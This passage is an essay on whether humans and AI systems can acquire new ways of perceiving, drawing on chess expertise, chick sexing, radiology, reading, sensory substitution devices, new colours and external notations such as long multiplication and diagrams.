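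Finished proofs are poor evidence of how anyone found them. Thurston observed that mathematicians have more and better figures in their heads than in their papers, because people are bad at turning spatial understanding back into a drawing. Similarly, a model could have something like a spatial representation and still produce pages of algebra, especially if it has to write proofs that Lean can check.

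Human experts don't always need a picture to accept such a result either. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude model to show that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a consistent way of labelling its points, patch by patch, with triplets of complex numbers. Mathematicians had been looking for one since 1947, and an influential 1996 paper had asserted that none exists. Kakaes quotes one geometer who called the write-up "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Another, Philip Engel, convinced himself by doing the computations and wrote a clearer account.

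Ordinary visual-spatial tests would not settle whether an AI system can represent spaces nobody can picture. A model that misjudges a photograph of stacked blocks may have trouble with photographs rather than with space, and one that does well may represent three dimensions well but have nothing comparable for four.

A better test would check for signs of a native representation. Researchers could describe new four- and eight-dimensional shapes to a model and have it answer questions about them immediately, without step-by-step reasoning. They could then rotate each shape, which changes its coordinates but not the shape itself, and ask again. A model with a native representation should give the same answers, while one that relies on familiar-looking numbers should do worse. The first model should also be able to use those answers in a longer argument.

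Researchers could also look inside the model. If its internal activity contains a map of the shape, then artificially rotating that map should change the model's answers just as rotating the shape would. Seeing that change would be good evidence of spatial representation, though failing to see it might just mean the researchers had looked for the wrong kind of map.

A model could fail all these tests and still have another kind of intuition. Thurston said that when he saw a knot diagram, he might write down a description of a certain algebraic group by a routine that felt like long multiplication. A system with enough practice might notice at once which algebraic tool suits a problem, as Ann notices two marks in a line. It would then have a native representation of algebra, which it could use to answer questions about spaces it doesn't perceive.

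## Do experts acquire new ways of perceiving?

Experts learn to see things in their field that beginners miss, and they often see them in less than a second. Most seem to do this with the same visual system and small working memory as everyone else, plus a large store of learned patterns. Reading comes closest to a new faculty, because it uses a patch of visual cortex for a task that it can't have evolved to do.

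### What practice changes

Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement, through practice, in what a person can pick out from sensory input. In a standard laboratory task, people see two vertical lines, one above the other, and say whether the upper one is slightly to the left or to the right. They get much better at this with practice, but they don't get better at judging alignment in general. According to *Transfer in Rule-Based Category Learning Depends on the Training Task*, if the experimenters turn the display by 90 degrees, so that the lines are horizontal, people do no better than before training.

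In many tasks, people improve rapidly over the first few trials and then slowly over hundreds or thousands, as *The time course of stimulus-specific perceptual learning* describes. *The Rapid Emergence of Stimulus Specific Perceptual Learning* (Hussain, McGraw and colleagues, 2012) examined how early people learn the particular pictures, as opposed to getting used to the task. Some people practiced identifying a set of faces for 105 trials and others for 840. The next day, switching to new faces reduced both groups' accuracy by the same amount, so the learning specific to the practiced faces had already happened in the first hundred trials or so.

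Perceptual learning can also spread beyond what was practiced. In *The N2pc Is Increased by Perceptual Learning*, people practiced a visual search task on one side of their field of view for several days. They improved by 52% and kept most of the gain for at least 30 days, and 83% of the gain carried over to the other side. *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity* proposes that learning stays narrow when the brain cells for the untrained conditions get neither stimulation nor attention, which would mean that the narrowness is partly a result of how people are trained.

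### Sixteen pieces in five seconds

Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players but think of better ones. He also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, and then reconstructed them from memory. On average, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and the master's advantage disappeared.

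A larger working memory would have helped the master with random boards too. Chase and Simon concluded that the master had "a short-term memory of average capacity" and a long-term memory full of familiar patterns. For example, a master could remember a castled king with its rook and three pawns as one chunk, while a beginner would have to remember five separate pieces.

They identified where each chunk began and ended by timing the players as they placed the pieces. Players put pieces down in bursts. Pieces within a burst tended to defend each other, stand side by side or match in colour and type, while pieces placed more than two seconds apart were related little more often than by chance. The master's first burst averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4.

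The master was expected to recall bigger chunks than the beginner but no more of them, yet averaged 7.7 chunks to the beginner's 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organize chunks into larger groups, or might fill in some pieces from general knowledge. De Groot had pointed out that a player could get more than 44% of the pieces right just by setting up a typical master position. The master scored 62% on the first set of positions and 81% on a later one, so guessing could explain only part of the performance.

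Strong chess players recall even random positions better than weak players do, though textbooks said for years that experts have no advantage with random material. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players beat the weakest in 12 of them. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided result about once in 600 tries. The exception was Chase and Simon's study, in which the master placed about two pieces correctly on random boards and the beginner three.

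The advantage on random boards is small, however. On chess's Elo rating scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Players rated 400 points higher recalled roughly one more piece on random boards and five more on real positions.

Gobet and Simon argue that chunks explain the small advantage as well as the large one. Someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will find a few of them on a random board by chance, and a computer program that had learned chunks from real games did the same. Masters may also know the empty board better than novices. They are quicker or more accurate, for instance, at saying whether e4 is black or white. Generally better memory is a less likely explanation, because the few studies that tested chess players' memory outside chess found no superiority. In *Experts’ memory superiority for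 domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) found a moderate link between expertise and memory for random material across many fields. They count this against theories that experts take in a scene as a whole, since random material has no larger structure to take in.

These studies are some of the best human evidence for the view that representation matters more than capacity. A master can hold about as many items in mind as a beginner but takes in far more at a glance. However, the master has to store roughly 50,000 chunks in long-term memory.

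The chunks are also less flexible than ordinary sight. People still recognize a chair when they see it in a mirror, but chess masters remember a position less well when experimenters mirror it left to right, even though every attack and defence stays the same.

### One minute of instruction

Hatcheries that sell eggs want to remove male chicks within hours of hatching. Professional chick sexers open the vent under the tail and look for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that they often claim to have no idea how they decide and say they just see a male or a female.

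Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professional chick sexers. On average, they had needed 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and more than three years to reach their best, 99.4% at 960 birds an hour. Biederman and Shiffrar also asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the important region in 18 pictures. They noticed that the bump in this region bulges in males and is flat or hollow in females.

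They put this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. Novices classified 60.5% of the pictures correctly before reading it and 84% afterwards, while novices who tried again without it didn't improve. The professionals got only 72%, because the pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types. Instruction also made the novices' mistakes more like the professionals', raising the correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures from 0.21 to 0.82.

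Much of what the professionals had learned to see turned out to be a contrast that human vision already handles well. A bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, and beginners just didn't know where to look for it. But this doesn't mean that a minute with the sheet can replace three years of training. The novices had instructions to study the pictures carefully, so they hadn't learned to decide in half a second. They also couldn't have handled a live bird, which a professional can gently squeeze to make the bump clearer.

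### Glimpses and gorillas

No one has found such a simple rule for what radiologists notice in a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Radiologists can tell normal mammograms from abnormal ones better than chance after seeing them for half a second. Untrained people can't do it even with unlimited time, according to *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists mammograms, some from women who developed cancer later. The radiologists sensed something abnormal even in images with no visible sign of cancer.

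This looks more like a new kind of perception than chick sexing does, but it is faint. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists judged the same half-second glimpses on two occasions. Only 13 agreed with their own earlier judgments well enough to meet a minimum standard of reliability, and agreement between radiologists was poor. People who glance twice at an everyday scene, such as a kitchen, usually recognize it as the same kind of place both times.

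Experts also miss things. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans and slipped a picture of a gorilla into some of them. Twenty radiologists didn't notice it. None of the untrained participants noticed it either, so the study doesn't show that expertise made the radiologists miss it.

Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found a case where expertise did seem to make people miss more. They asked fingerprint analysts and novices to compare pairs of prints, the last of which contained a gorilla. When the gorilla was small and near the edge, six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices saw it, not a reliable difference. When it covered most of the print and looked like thickened ridges, two of 20 analysts and nine of 20 novices saw it. The analysts had looked at that pair for twice as long, and matched prints much more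 accurately overall. The result is somewhat fragile, because the analysts were about twice as old as the novices, and the difference was no longer significant when Robson and Tangen counted only people who mentioned the gorilla before any follow-up questions.

Their explanation is that fingerprint analysts learn to disregard ridge thickness, because the same finger leaves thicker ridges when it presses harder. This skill makes their perception invariant to thickness, but it also means they miss any information that thickness carries. A codic cortex that ignored variable names would likewise miss a message hidden in them.

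### A patch of brain for reading

People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, which is too short for evolution to have produced a reading module. Yet literate adults have a "visual word form area", a region on the underside of the brain, usually on the left, that responds strongly to strings of letters. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed that learning cultural inventions such as reading repurposes older brain circuits. *Exploring pattern recognition* calls this the recycling hypothesis.

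Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned the brains of ten six-year-olds six or seven times, before and during the first year of school, while the children looked at words, faces, houses, tools and other pictures. As the children learned to read, a response to words appeared in a patch of cortex that had previously responded weakly to tools. The patch kept its preference for tools, and responses to other kinds of picture stayed largely stable. Reading seems to have developed in an area with no strong specialty, without displacing face recognition.

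The visual word form area is associated with reading skill. *Word selectivity in high-level visual cortex and reading skill* (Kubota, Joo and colleagues, 2018) found that only skilled readers had a region that responded more to words than to objects. It is less clear which causes the other. *Small or absent Visual Word Form Area is a trait of dyslexia* links the area's size to a lasting reading difficulty, so a poorly developed area might cause poor reading as well as result from it.

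Fluent reading has all the marks of a native representation. Readers recognize a word almost at once, even in capitals or in a font they have never seen. They can read a new word such as "blicket", and most of their working memory is free for thinking about the meaning. Reading takes several years to learn at school, but fluent readers find it hard to look at a word without reading it.

### A module for faces or for expertise?

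In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues named the fusiform face area, a region near the word area that responds more to faces than to other things. Kanwisher holds that it is specialized for faces. Isabel Gauthier argues that it serves expertise more generally, by distinguishing similar things of any kind a person has learned to tell apart. On her view, most people use it mainly for faces, but birdwatchers also use it for warblers.

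Gauthier's team trained people to tell apart Greebles, invented creatures with a shared body plan, and also tested experts on birds and cars. Their face area responded to the objects they were expert in. Critics replied that Greebles resemble faces, and *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* cites experiments that trace the response to facial features in the objects, but also more detailed scans that again link the area to expertise. The behavioural evidence is also mixed. Turning a face upside down makes it much harder to recognize. One study found the same effect when dog experts looked at dogs, but *Beyond perceptual expertise* notes that another team failed to replicate it.

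Evidence from infants and blind people gives Kanwisher some support. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* reports that even the youngest infants scanned responded detectably to faces in about the right place, although they had already seen many faces. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* describes people blind from an early age who learned to recognize faces, houses and shapes from sounds. Faces activated the left face area. Training alone doesn't easily explain this, since the participants had trained on all three categories.

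Experiments with neural networks support a role for experience. Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, trained 1,224 networks on sets of two to 300,000 photographs of upright white adults' faces. With more training, the networks improved steeply on upright white adult faces, less on Asian and infant faces, and very little on upside-down ones. Human children develop in a similar way. Guy and colleagues point out that the results show what experience can do in a network but don't establish that it is the only cause in people.

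A third possibility is that the face area doesn't detect faces as such. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained networks to predict how people's visual areas respond to photographs. The network for the face area learned to respond to heads without being given labels for them. It still responded mainly to heads when they removed every picture of a person from its training. The face area may therefore respond to general patterns that faces happen to match best. However, the network was trained to predict the responses of people who had seen faces all their lives.

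Across the whole object-recognition region, some cells of the model responded most strongly to faces, bodies, text or food, but none did so for cars or thousands of other concepts. So the brain probably doesn't develop a separate patch for everything we see often. However, the scans were too coarse to detect small groups of neurons, and the participants weren't chosen for any special expertise.

### New faculties or old ones?

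Much of this evidence fits Yudkowsky's view that Kasparov has a visual cortex and powerful concepts but no chess cortex. Chick sexers use a difference in shape that anyone can see. In Chase and Simon's study, over three quarters of the chess master's chunks belonged to just three familiar types, such as chains of pawns. Even the word area is a part of the visual cortex that has taken on a second function.

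Chase and Simon described the same kind of expertise as a change in perception. In their view, practice replaces "slow, conscious deductive reasoning" with "fast, unconscious perceptual processing", so a master is right to speak of seeing a good move. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's view of where the skill comes from, because a learned pattern that reaches awareness as quickly as a face does functions as a perceptual feature, whether or not it has a dedicated brain area.

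Most expertise falls between reading and ordinary reasoning when judged by the marks of a native representation. Chase and Simon's master recognized four of nine positions from a book of chess puzzles within a second, but had only average recall when the pieces were scrambled. The chick sexers could listen to music while sexing a chick, but four of the five said they couldn't talk or think of anything else.

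The more important limit may be what experts can see. A chess master can learn to see patterns in the pieces, but the tree of possible continuations isn't visible, so masters still have to search it move by move. Yudkowsky thought that Kasparov perceived deep regularities in the game "rather than the great search tree itself". Perceiving the whole tree would require input that a chessboard doesn't provide.

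## Can a new sense be added to a brain?

People and animals can learn to use signals that their senses don't provide, sometimes within hours. It is less clear that they gain anything comparable to sight. Added signals work best when they are simple, like the direction of north, or when the brain already has machinery that suits them, as with an extra colour. A sense for code would need both a new input and something to find the important features in the code.

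### Feeling and hearing pictures

In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues described a device that let blind people feel pictures on their backs. The person sat in a dentist's chair with 400 vibrating points in its backrest and steered a television camera by hand. Each point corresponded to one part of the picture and vibrated when that part was bright. A cup in front of the camera produced a cup-shaped pattern on the skin, which slid across the back when the camera turned and grew when the cup came nearer. This is sensory substitution, which delivers the information of a missing sense through a working one.

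According to *The co-constitution of the self and the world*, people who actively used this device learned to perceive the position and shape of distant objects. *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears* (Deroy and Auvray, 2012) reviews the decades of research that followed. Most users of picture-to-touch devices can walk around and avoid obstacles within an hour or two. A version that stimulates the tongue takes about eight hours to learn reasonably well. Some users have said that they stopped noticing the vibrations and became aware of the objects instead. But the best-known report of this kind came from a philosophy student, who may have had ideas about what he ought to experience. He also said that the objects had no depth.

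Other devices use the ears. One called the vOICe, whose capital letters stand for "Oh I see", sweeps across a picture from left to right and turns it into sound. Higher parts of the picture have a higher pitch, and brighter parts are louder. A bright line climbing from the bottom left to the top right becomes a rising tone. A letter L starts as many pitches at once, for the upright, and continues as a single low tone. Trained users can point to objects, recognize them and sort them into categories.

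People using sensory substitution devices are slower and less accurate than people using ordinary sight, hearing or touch, and they need more effort. Deroy and Auvray add that no one has shown that users can track or identify several objects at once, which sighted people do whenever they look at a room. *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* notes that blind people still rarely use such devices. Many do read Braille, but *How well do you see what you hear?* points out that Braille replaces only one function of sight. Building a device that can convey any possible scene is much harder.

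### Perceiving or reading?

Deroy and Auvray argue that users of these devices learn to decode a signal, much as children learn to read, rather than acquiring a new kind of perception. Children already understand speech when they start reading, and letters give them a second way to recognize words they know. Similarly, someone who recognizes a right angle through the vOICe already knows what a right angle is. Users usually get explicit lessons in the code, whereas nobody needs lessons to see. They also identify a new object faster if it belongs to a category they have practiced with, which suggests that they rely partly on knowing what things are.

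One objection to comparing these devices with reading is that people can improve at using them without anyone explaining the code. Deroy and Auvray answer that some children also work out the basics of reading by themselves. Even if the comparison holds, users could still acquire a native representation, since fluent reading has all the marks of one. The bigger problem for that idea is that users remain much slower than fluent readers and have to try harder.

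Users' descriptions don't settle the question. In one study, blindfolded sighted people tended to compare the vOICe to seeing when locating objects and to hearing when identifying them. Some said it was like having sonar. In another, researchers applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex of blind people who had trained with the tongue device. Three of the eight who had gone blind early and one of the five who had gone blind late felt something on their tongues, which none had felt before training. The training had linked their visual cortex to touch, but they still felt the sensation as touch.

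### A sense of north

Sensory augmentation gives people information that human senses don't provide. In *Beyond sensory substitution*, Nagel, Carl and colleagues (2005) tested a compass belt that vibrates on the side of the waist facing north. After six weeks of training, wearers performed better on the tests with the belt, but their performance varied more when the belt contradicted their other senses. Half of the wearers reported a qualitative change in their experience.

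König, Schumann and colleagues (2016), in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, had nine people wear such a belt all day for seven weeks. Five others went without one, and both groups practiced navigating outdoors for about an hour and a half a day. Eight of the nine wearers reported a new sense of space, though they did not feel the magnetic field itself. One said that space was "getting wider and deeper".

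The objective results were weaker. Wearers had more rapid-eye-movement sleep on the first night of training, which König and colleagues had predicted because such sleep helps people learn skills. But another sleep measure fell when they had expected it to rise. Brain activity in the scanner changed over the seven weeks, but the overall change did not differ significantly between wearers and controls, so the belt may not have caused it. The belt also made no significant difference when participants walked winding routes while memorizing numbers and then had to return to the start.

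Schmidt, König and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, suspected that these routes were too short. The routes fit into an area about 20 metres across, so people could probably find the way back using only the balance organs of the inner ear. In a larger study, 27 people trained with the belt for six weeks and then explored a virtual city for two and a half hours while wearing it. Another 26 people explored the city without the belt or the training. The belt group's median error in pointing to buildings was about 10 degrees smaller, and their median time to find a building was 44 seconds shorter. They were also about 80 degrees more accurate at pointing north with the belt switched off, but nobody had told the control group where north was, so this comparison means little.

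The other gains are more meaningful, but six weeks of paying attention to directions might have helped even without a belt. The statistical tests also treated each attempt as a separate observation, which makes the results look more certain than they are. For pointing to buildings, the roughly 3,000 attempts per group came from 27 people in one group and 26 in the other. The belt probably helps people navigate, but not by much.

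### Electrodes in rats

Signals can also go directly to the brain. In *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, Thomson, Zea and colleagues (2017) fitted rats with four infrared detectors around the head. Each detector sent electrical pulses to its own spot in the brain, and stronger light made the pulses more frequent. In a round chamber with four ports, the rats got water if they chose the port with the infrared light on.

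All of these rats had first practiced with visible lights. Rats with electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch took about four days to learn the infrared version, while those with electrodes in the visual cortex typically succeeded on the first day. But among six other rats that had never practiced with visible lights, those with electrodes in the visual cortex had no such advantage. The faster learning therefore probably came from earlier experience with a similar task, rather than from the visual cortex being better at learning new signals in general.

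Rats could also combine the new signal with their ordinary senses. Six learned to choose the port that had both a visible and an infrared light, and to ignore ports that had only one. Eight others judged the width of a gap with their whiskers. Electrodes in the brain area that handles touch did not make these rats worse at the task, and some rats improved.

In 2015 Hiroaki Norimoto and Yuji Ikegaya stitched the eyelids of 11 rats shut and connected a compass to each rat's visual cortex. The device sent pulses to the cortex when the rat's head pointed north or south, as Popular Science's *Brain-Implanted Compasses Let Blind Rats Navigate A Maze* describes. According to Akst's *Sensing North*, the rats found their way through mazes as efficiently as sighted ones.

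### New colours

Male squirrel monkeys have only two kinds of cone pigment, so they can't distinguish certain colours from grey. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso and colleagues used a virus to give two adult males the gene for a human pigment sensitive to red light. The monkeys had to touch a patch of coloured dots among grey ones. About 20 weeks after the treatment, when their cones were making plenty of the new pigment, they began to find patches they had always missed. They could still do so more than two years later.

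The new ability appeared together with the pigment, with no long period of learning afterwards. This is probably because the retina and brain already compare signals from neighbouring cones, so the new pigment gave existing circuits another difference to detect. The monkeys gained an extra dimension of colour discrimination, though the test can't show what the new colours look like to them.

In people with normal vision, any light that strongly stimulates the medium-wavelength cones also stimulates at least one of the other two kinds. In 2025 James Fong, Hannah Doyle and colleagues got around this by mapping the individual cones in a small part of the retina and aiming laser pulses almost entirely at the medium-wavelength ones. Their five participants saw an extremely saturated blue-green, which the researchers named "olo". The participants had to add white light to it before it matched even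 the purest ordinary light. When the researchers made the laser miss its targets, the colour disappeared.

The participants needed no training. The vision scientist John Barbur objected that olo was a more saturated green, not a new colour. Olo lies outside the normal range, but it is an extreme value on scales that human vision already has, whereas the monkeys gained a new scale.

### Two hours of flying

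Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual flying experience changes neural responses to seeing wings*, tested whether the brain would accept a new body part. Twenty-five people had four half-hour sessions of virtual flying in a week. They flapped their arms to move a pair of wings and learned to stretch the wings on the way down and fold them on the way up. The share of rings they flew through rose from 45% to 75%. On a seven-point scale, their sense of controlling the wings rose from 5.1 to 6.1.

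Before and after the training, Xiong and colleagues scanned the participants' brains while showing them pictures of wings, body parts and other objects. They focused on the occipitotemporal cortex, a region toward the back and side of the brain that includes areas that respond to pictures of bodies. After training, this region responded more strongly to wings, relative to the other pictures, than it had before. On the right side, its pattern of activity for wings became more like its pattern for arms and hands. Its activity also became more closely coordinated with activity in areas that help control movement and sense the body.

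These changes were about as large for ordinary birds' wings as for the virtual ones. Participants also couldn't see their wings during the main flying tasks, so the changes are unlikely to come from familiarity with a particular picture and probably had more to do with what wings are for. Earlier studies had found the opposite effect in skilled users of tools and artificial limbs, whose brains came to distinguish the device more sharply from a hand. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the results differ because those users see their own arm and the device together, while the flyers couldn't see their arms.

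Even after training, wings produced less activity in the body-selective area than real limbs did, and their activity pattern remained closer to those of tools and animal tails. People whose brains changed more did not fly significantly better, although 25 people may be too few to detect such a link. The study also had no untrained group for comparison. Yanchao Bi, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *25 people learned to fly with virtual wings* that participants "began to see the wings as part of their own bodies", but the paper states that wings have not become part of the normal body representation.

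### Does the cortex take on new work?

The visual cortex of blind people becomes active when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. Researchers often describe this as reorganization, in which an unused brain area takes on a new function. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that such claims are exaggerated. By their definition, an area has reorganized only if it gets a new kind of input, performs a new computation and affects behaviour as a result. They conclude that no known case meets this standard.

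The most dramatic candidate is an experiment in which researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing system. The auditory cortex then developed a map of the slants of lines, which is normally a feature of the visual cortex. When the researchers destroyed this area, the ferrets became very bad at reporting lights seen through the redirected fibres. Makin and Krakauer reply that the ferrets only had to notice a light, which doesn't require a map of slants. They also think that the auditory and visual cortex have similar basic circuits, so the area may have applied its usual kind of processing to a new input.

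Deaf cats are better than hearing cats at locating lights at the edge of their vision. They lose this advantage when researchers use cooling to switch off a part of the auditory cortex that locates sounds in hearing cats. In deaf cats, this part still locates things, but it uses visual input. Makin and Krakauer also point to children born with dense cataracts. Some had surgery as late as age 12 and had some vision immediately afterward, which would be surprising if their visual cortex had taken on an entirely different function.

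*Cross-modal neuroplasticity in partial hearing loss* cites experiments showing that changes of this kind cause the sharper senses of deaf and blind animals and people. Makin and Krakauer can accept much of this, because they deny only that the changes involve a new kind of computation. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues challenge that denial more directly in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (2026). They consider the strict criteria reasonable, but note that in people born blind, the visual cortex responds more strongly to sentences with complicated grammar and is sensitive to how hard a mathematical problem is. This is hard to explain as a visual area doing its usual work with a different input, or as an old connection that has become stronger. Still, they don't claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation.

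Neither view gives much reason to expect that adding a new signal would give a brain a kind of processing that none of its parts had before. If Makin and Krakauer are right, the signal can use only the kinds of processing that the area receiving it already performs, such as locating things or recognizing shapes. If their critics are right, a visual area can help with grammar and arithmetic, but other parts of the human brain already do both and could guide the visual area.

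### What limits a new sense

One limit is bandwidth, the amount of information a channel can carry. The dentist's chair had 400 points, while about a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. More points would help only until they were too close together for the skin to tell apart. Deroy and Auvray doubt that touch could ever replace vision for driving a car or playing basketball.

The borrowed sense also has its own structure. A square pressed on the skin feels square, so a picture on the skin relies on a match between sight and touch that people already know. The vOICe's code is largely arbitrary, and users have to learn that a high pitch means a high position. *Designing sensory-substitution devices* therefore recommends that designers first work out which aspects of a scene matter most and what the receiving sense can handle.

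Age matters more for some abilities than for others. In babies born with dense cataracts in both eyes, each week of delay before surgery reduces the sharpness of their later vision, according to *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery*. Cochlear implants, which send sound signals to the hearing nerve, help deaf children most when implanted before their first birthday, but Makin and Krakauer note that children over seven can still gain a reasonable amount of hearing. The colour-blind monkeys and infrared-sensing rats were adults. Adults may do better with a new signal that suits their mature circuits than with one those circuits needed to develop.

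### From north to code

In *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* (2023), Eagleman and Perrotta are optimistic about adding new senses through the skin. They have ties to a company that makes such devices. One wristband they discuss splits sound into frequencies, which is part of the ear's normal job, before turning it into vibrations, so the device does some of the feature extraction before the brain gets the signal.

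The compass belt is an extreme example of this. It gives the wearer a single useful fact, the direction of north, which the compass has already measured, so the wearer only has to learn how to use it. Programmers have nearly the opposite problem, because they can already see every character of a program, but the characters don't make it obvious what the program computes.

Playing a program as sound wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a device plays a note for each number the two Fibonacci programs produce when n = 6, with higher notes for larger numbers. The iterative program plays 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. The recursive one plays 25 notes, beginning 1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 3, because it repeats many calculations. A listener would hear two different tunes and could easily miss that both programs follow the same rule. The device could make the tunes identical by sorting the recursive program's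 notes by the input to each call and keeping only one note for each input. But then the device would have found the invariant, and the listener would only hear the result.

Molecules raise the same difficulty, because a device that turned the coordinates of a molecule's atoms into vibrations would produce a different pattern whenever the molecule rotated. A picture works better because human vision is good at recognizing solid objects from different angles. However, shape alone isn't enough to predict how strongly a drug will attach to a protein, which also depends on properties such as electric charge.

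An AI can receive code or atomic coordinates directly, so it doesn't have the problem of delivering a new signal to a brain. The compass experiments support one part of Yudkowsky's proposal for a codic cortex, the idea that a mind can use features from a new source in its other thinking. They provide much less evidence about how any system would extract such features from code.

The ferrets provide better evidence on that point. Their auditory cortex received visual signals and developed cells that responded to lines of a particular slant, though no one had specified slant as an important feature. This suggests that a general learning system can find some features of a new domain by itself, at least early in life. But the slant of a line is visible in one small part of a picture, while what a program computes can depend on instructions hundreds of lines apart. A system that learns to detect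 slants might therefore never learn to see what a program does.

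## Can notation and tools replace a built-in faculty?

Notation and tools can do much of what a built-in faculty would do, as long as somebody has worked out which features matter and the user can take in the results a few at a time. The physicist David Deutsch goes further, arguing that with enough speed and memory, people can think anything any other mind can. He may be right about what people could eventually understand, but his argument doesn't show that they would notice the same things as a mind with the built-in faculty.

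### 47 times 36

An external representation holds information outside the head, for example on paper, a screen or an abacus. It can save a lot of work, as in long multiplication.

```
     47
   × 36
   ----
    282     47 × 6
   1410     47 × 30
   ----
   1692
```

Multiplying 47 by 36 takes four multiplications of single digits and four small additions, two for the carried digits and two in the bottom row. With paper, you need to remember only one carried digit at a time. Without paper, after working out 7 × 3 = 21, you would have to remember nine digits: the four in the question, the 282 from the first row, the 1 you would have written down and the 2 to carry.

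In Roman numerals without subtraction, 47 is XXXXVII and 36 is XXXVI. ThatsMaths' *Cumbersome Calculations in Ancient Rome* (2019) describes a method that multiplies every letter of one number by every letter of the other. This takes 7 × 5 = 35 multiplications, but each is easy. X times X is C, X times V is L, V times V is XXV, and multiplying by I changes nothing. The products add up to 12 Cs, 7 Ls, 12 Xs, 4 Vs and 2 Is. Five rounds of exchanges, such as two Vs for an X, reduce these to MDCLXXXXII, or 1,692.

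| | Digits | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Products of two symbols | 4 | 35 |
| Additions or rounds of exchanges | 4 | 5 |
| Multiplication facts to know, apart from those with 0 or 1 | 36 | 3 |
| To remember, with paper | one carried digit | which pair of letters comes next |
| To remember, without paper | up to nine digits | twelve letters and five running totals |

In *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, Zhang and Norman (1993) explain the advantage of digits by splitting each small multiplication into five steps. To multiply the 4 in 47 by the 3 in 36, you find the power of ten for each digit, add the powers, find the value of each digit, multiply the values, and attach the combined power to the product. Both digits are in the tens column, so their product is 12 hundreds.

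In our numerals, a digit's position shows its power of ten, so the steps that involve powers take place on paper, and only the two steps that involve values are left to do mentally. The ancient Greeks used different letters for 4, 40 and 400, so a reader had to do all five steps mentally, including separating value from power.

Schlimm and Neth (2008), in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices*, dispute the low reputation of Roman numerals. They modelled arithmetic procedures for Roman and Arabic numerals and concluded that the two systems are "computationally similar", with trade-offs between them. The table partly supports this. Roman numerals require more steps but far fewer memorized facts, and someone who noticed the repeated letters could replace the 35 products with nine and some counting. The Romans could also calculate on a counting board, which Zhang and Norman put in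 the same class as the abacus because position shows the power of ten on both.

### What a diagram saves

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, used a pulley problem to compare words and pictures. A rope runs over pulley A and holds up a small weight at one end and part of a large weight at the other. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley C holds up the rest of the large weight. The task is to find how heavy the large weight is if everything balances.

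If the small weight is 1, the first rope pulls with a force of 1 at each end, so pulley A pulls on the second rope with a force of 2. The second rope pulls up on both sides of pulley C, for a total force of 4. The large weight hangs from pulley C and the first rope, so it weighs 4 + 1 = 5.

Larkin and Simon worked through the problem as a simple program would, using the same four rules of physics and seven inferences for both versions. When the facts were in a list, the program had to search for the ones it needed at each step, and it examined 138 items. When the facts were arranged by location, as in a diagram, the next useful fact was nearly always next to the last one, so the program needed almost no search and its few false starts failed immediately.

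The figure of 138 depends on Larkin and Simon's assumption that the program reads the list in order, and they didn't test people. But the comparison shows that a diagram can help without adding information or improving the reasoning. They also point out that a diagram helps only someone who knows how to draw conclusions from it. Physics students who "refuse to draw diagrams" may lack the rules that would make drawing them worthwhile.

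### Turning the piece on the screen

In the video game Tetris, the player turns and moves falling pieces so that they fit together at the bottom of the screen. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, noticed that players turned the pieces more often than they needed to. An L-shaped piece has four orientations, so a player who decided where it should go before touching it would make 1.5 turns on average. Players made more than that, and sometimes started turning a piece before all of it was visible.

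Kirsh and Maglio argued that many of the extra turns were a way of thinking. A player can turn a piece by 90 degrees on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, plus perhaps 200 to choose the button. They estimated from a pilot test with three players that turning it mentally takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, so it is quicker to turn the piece on the screen and look.

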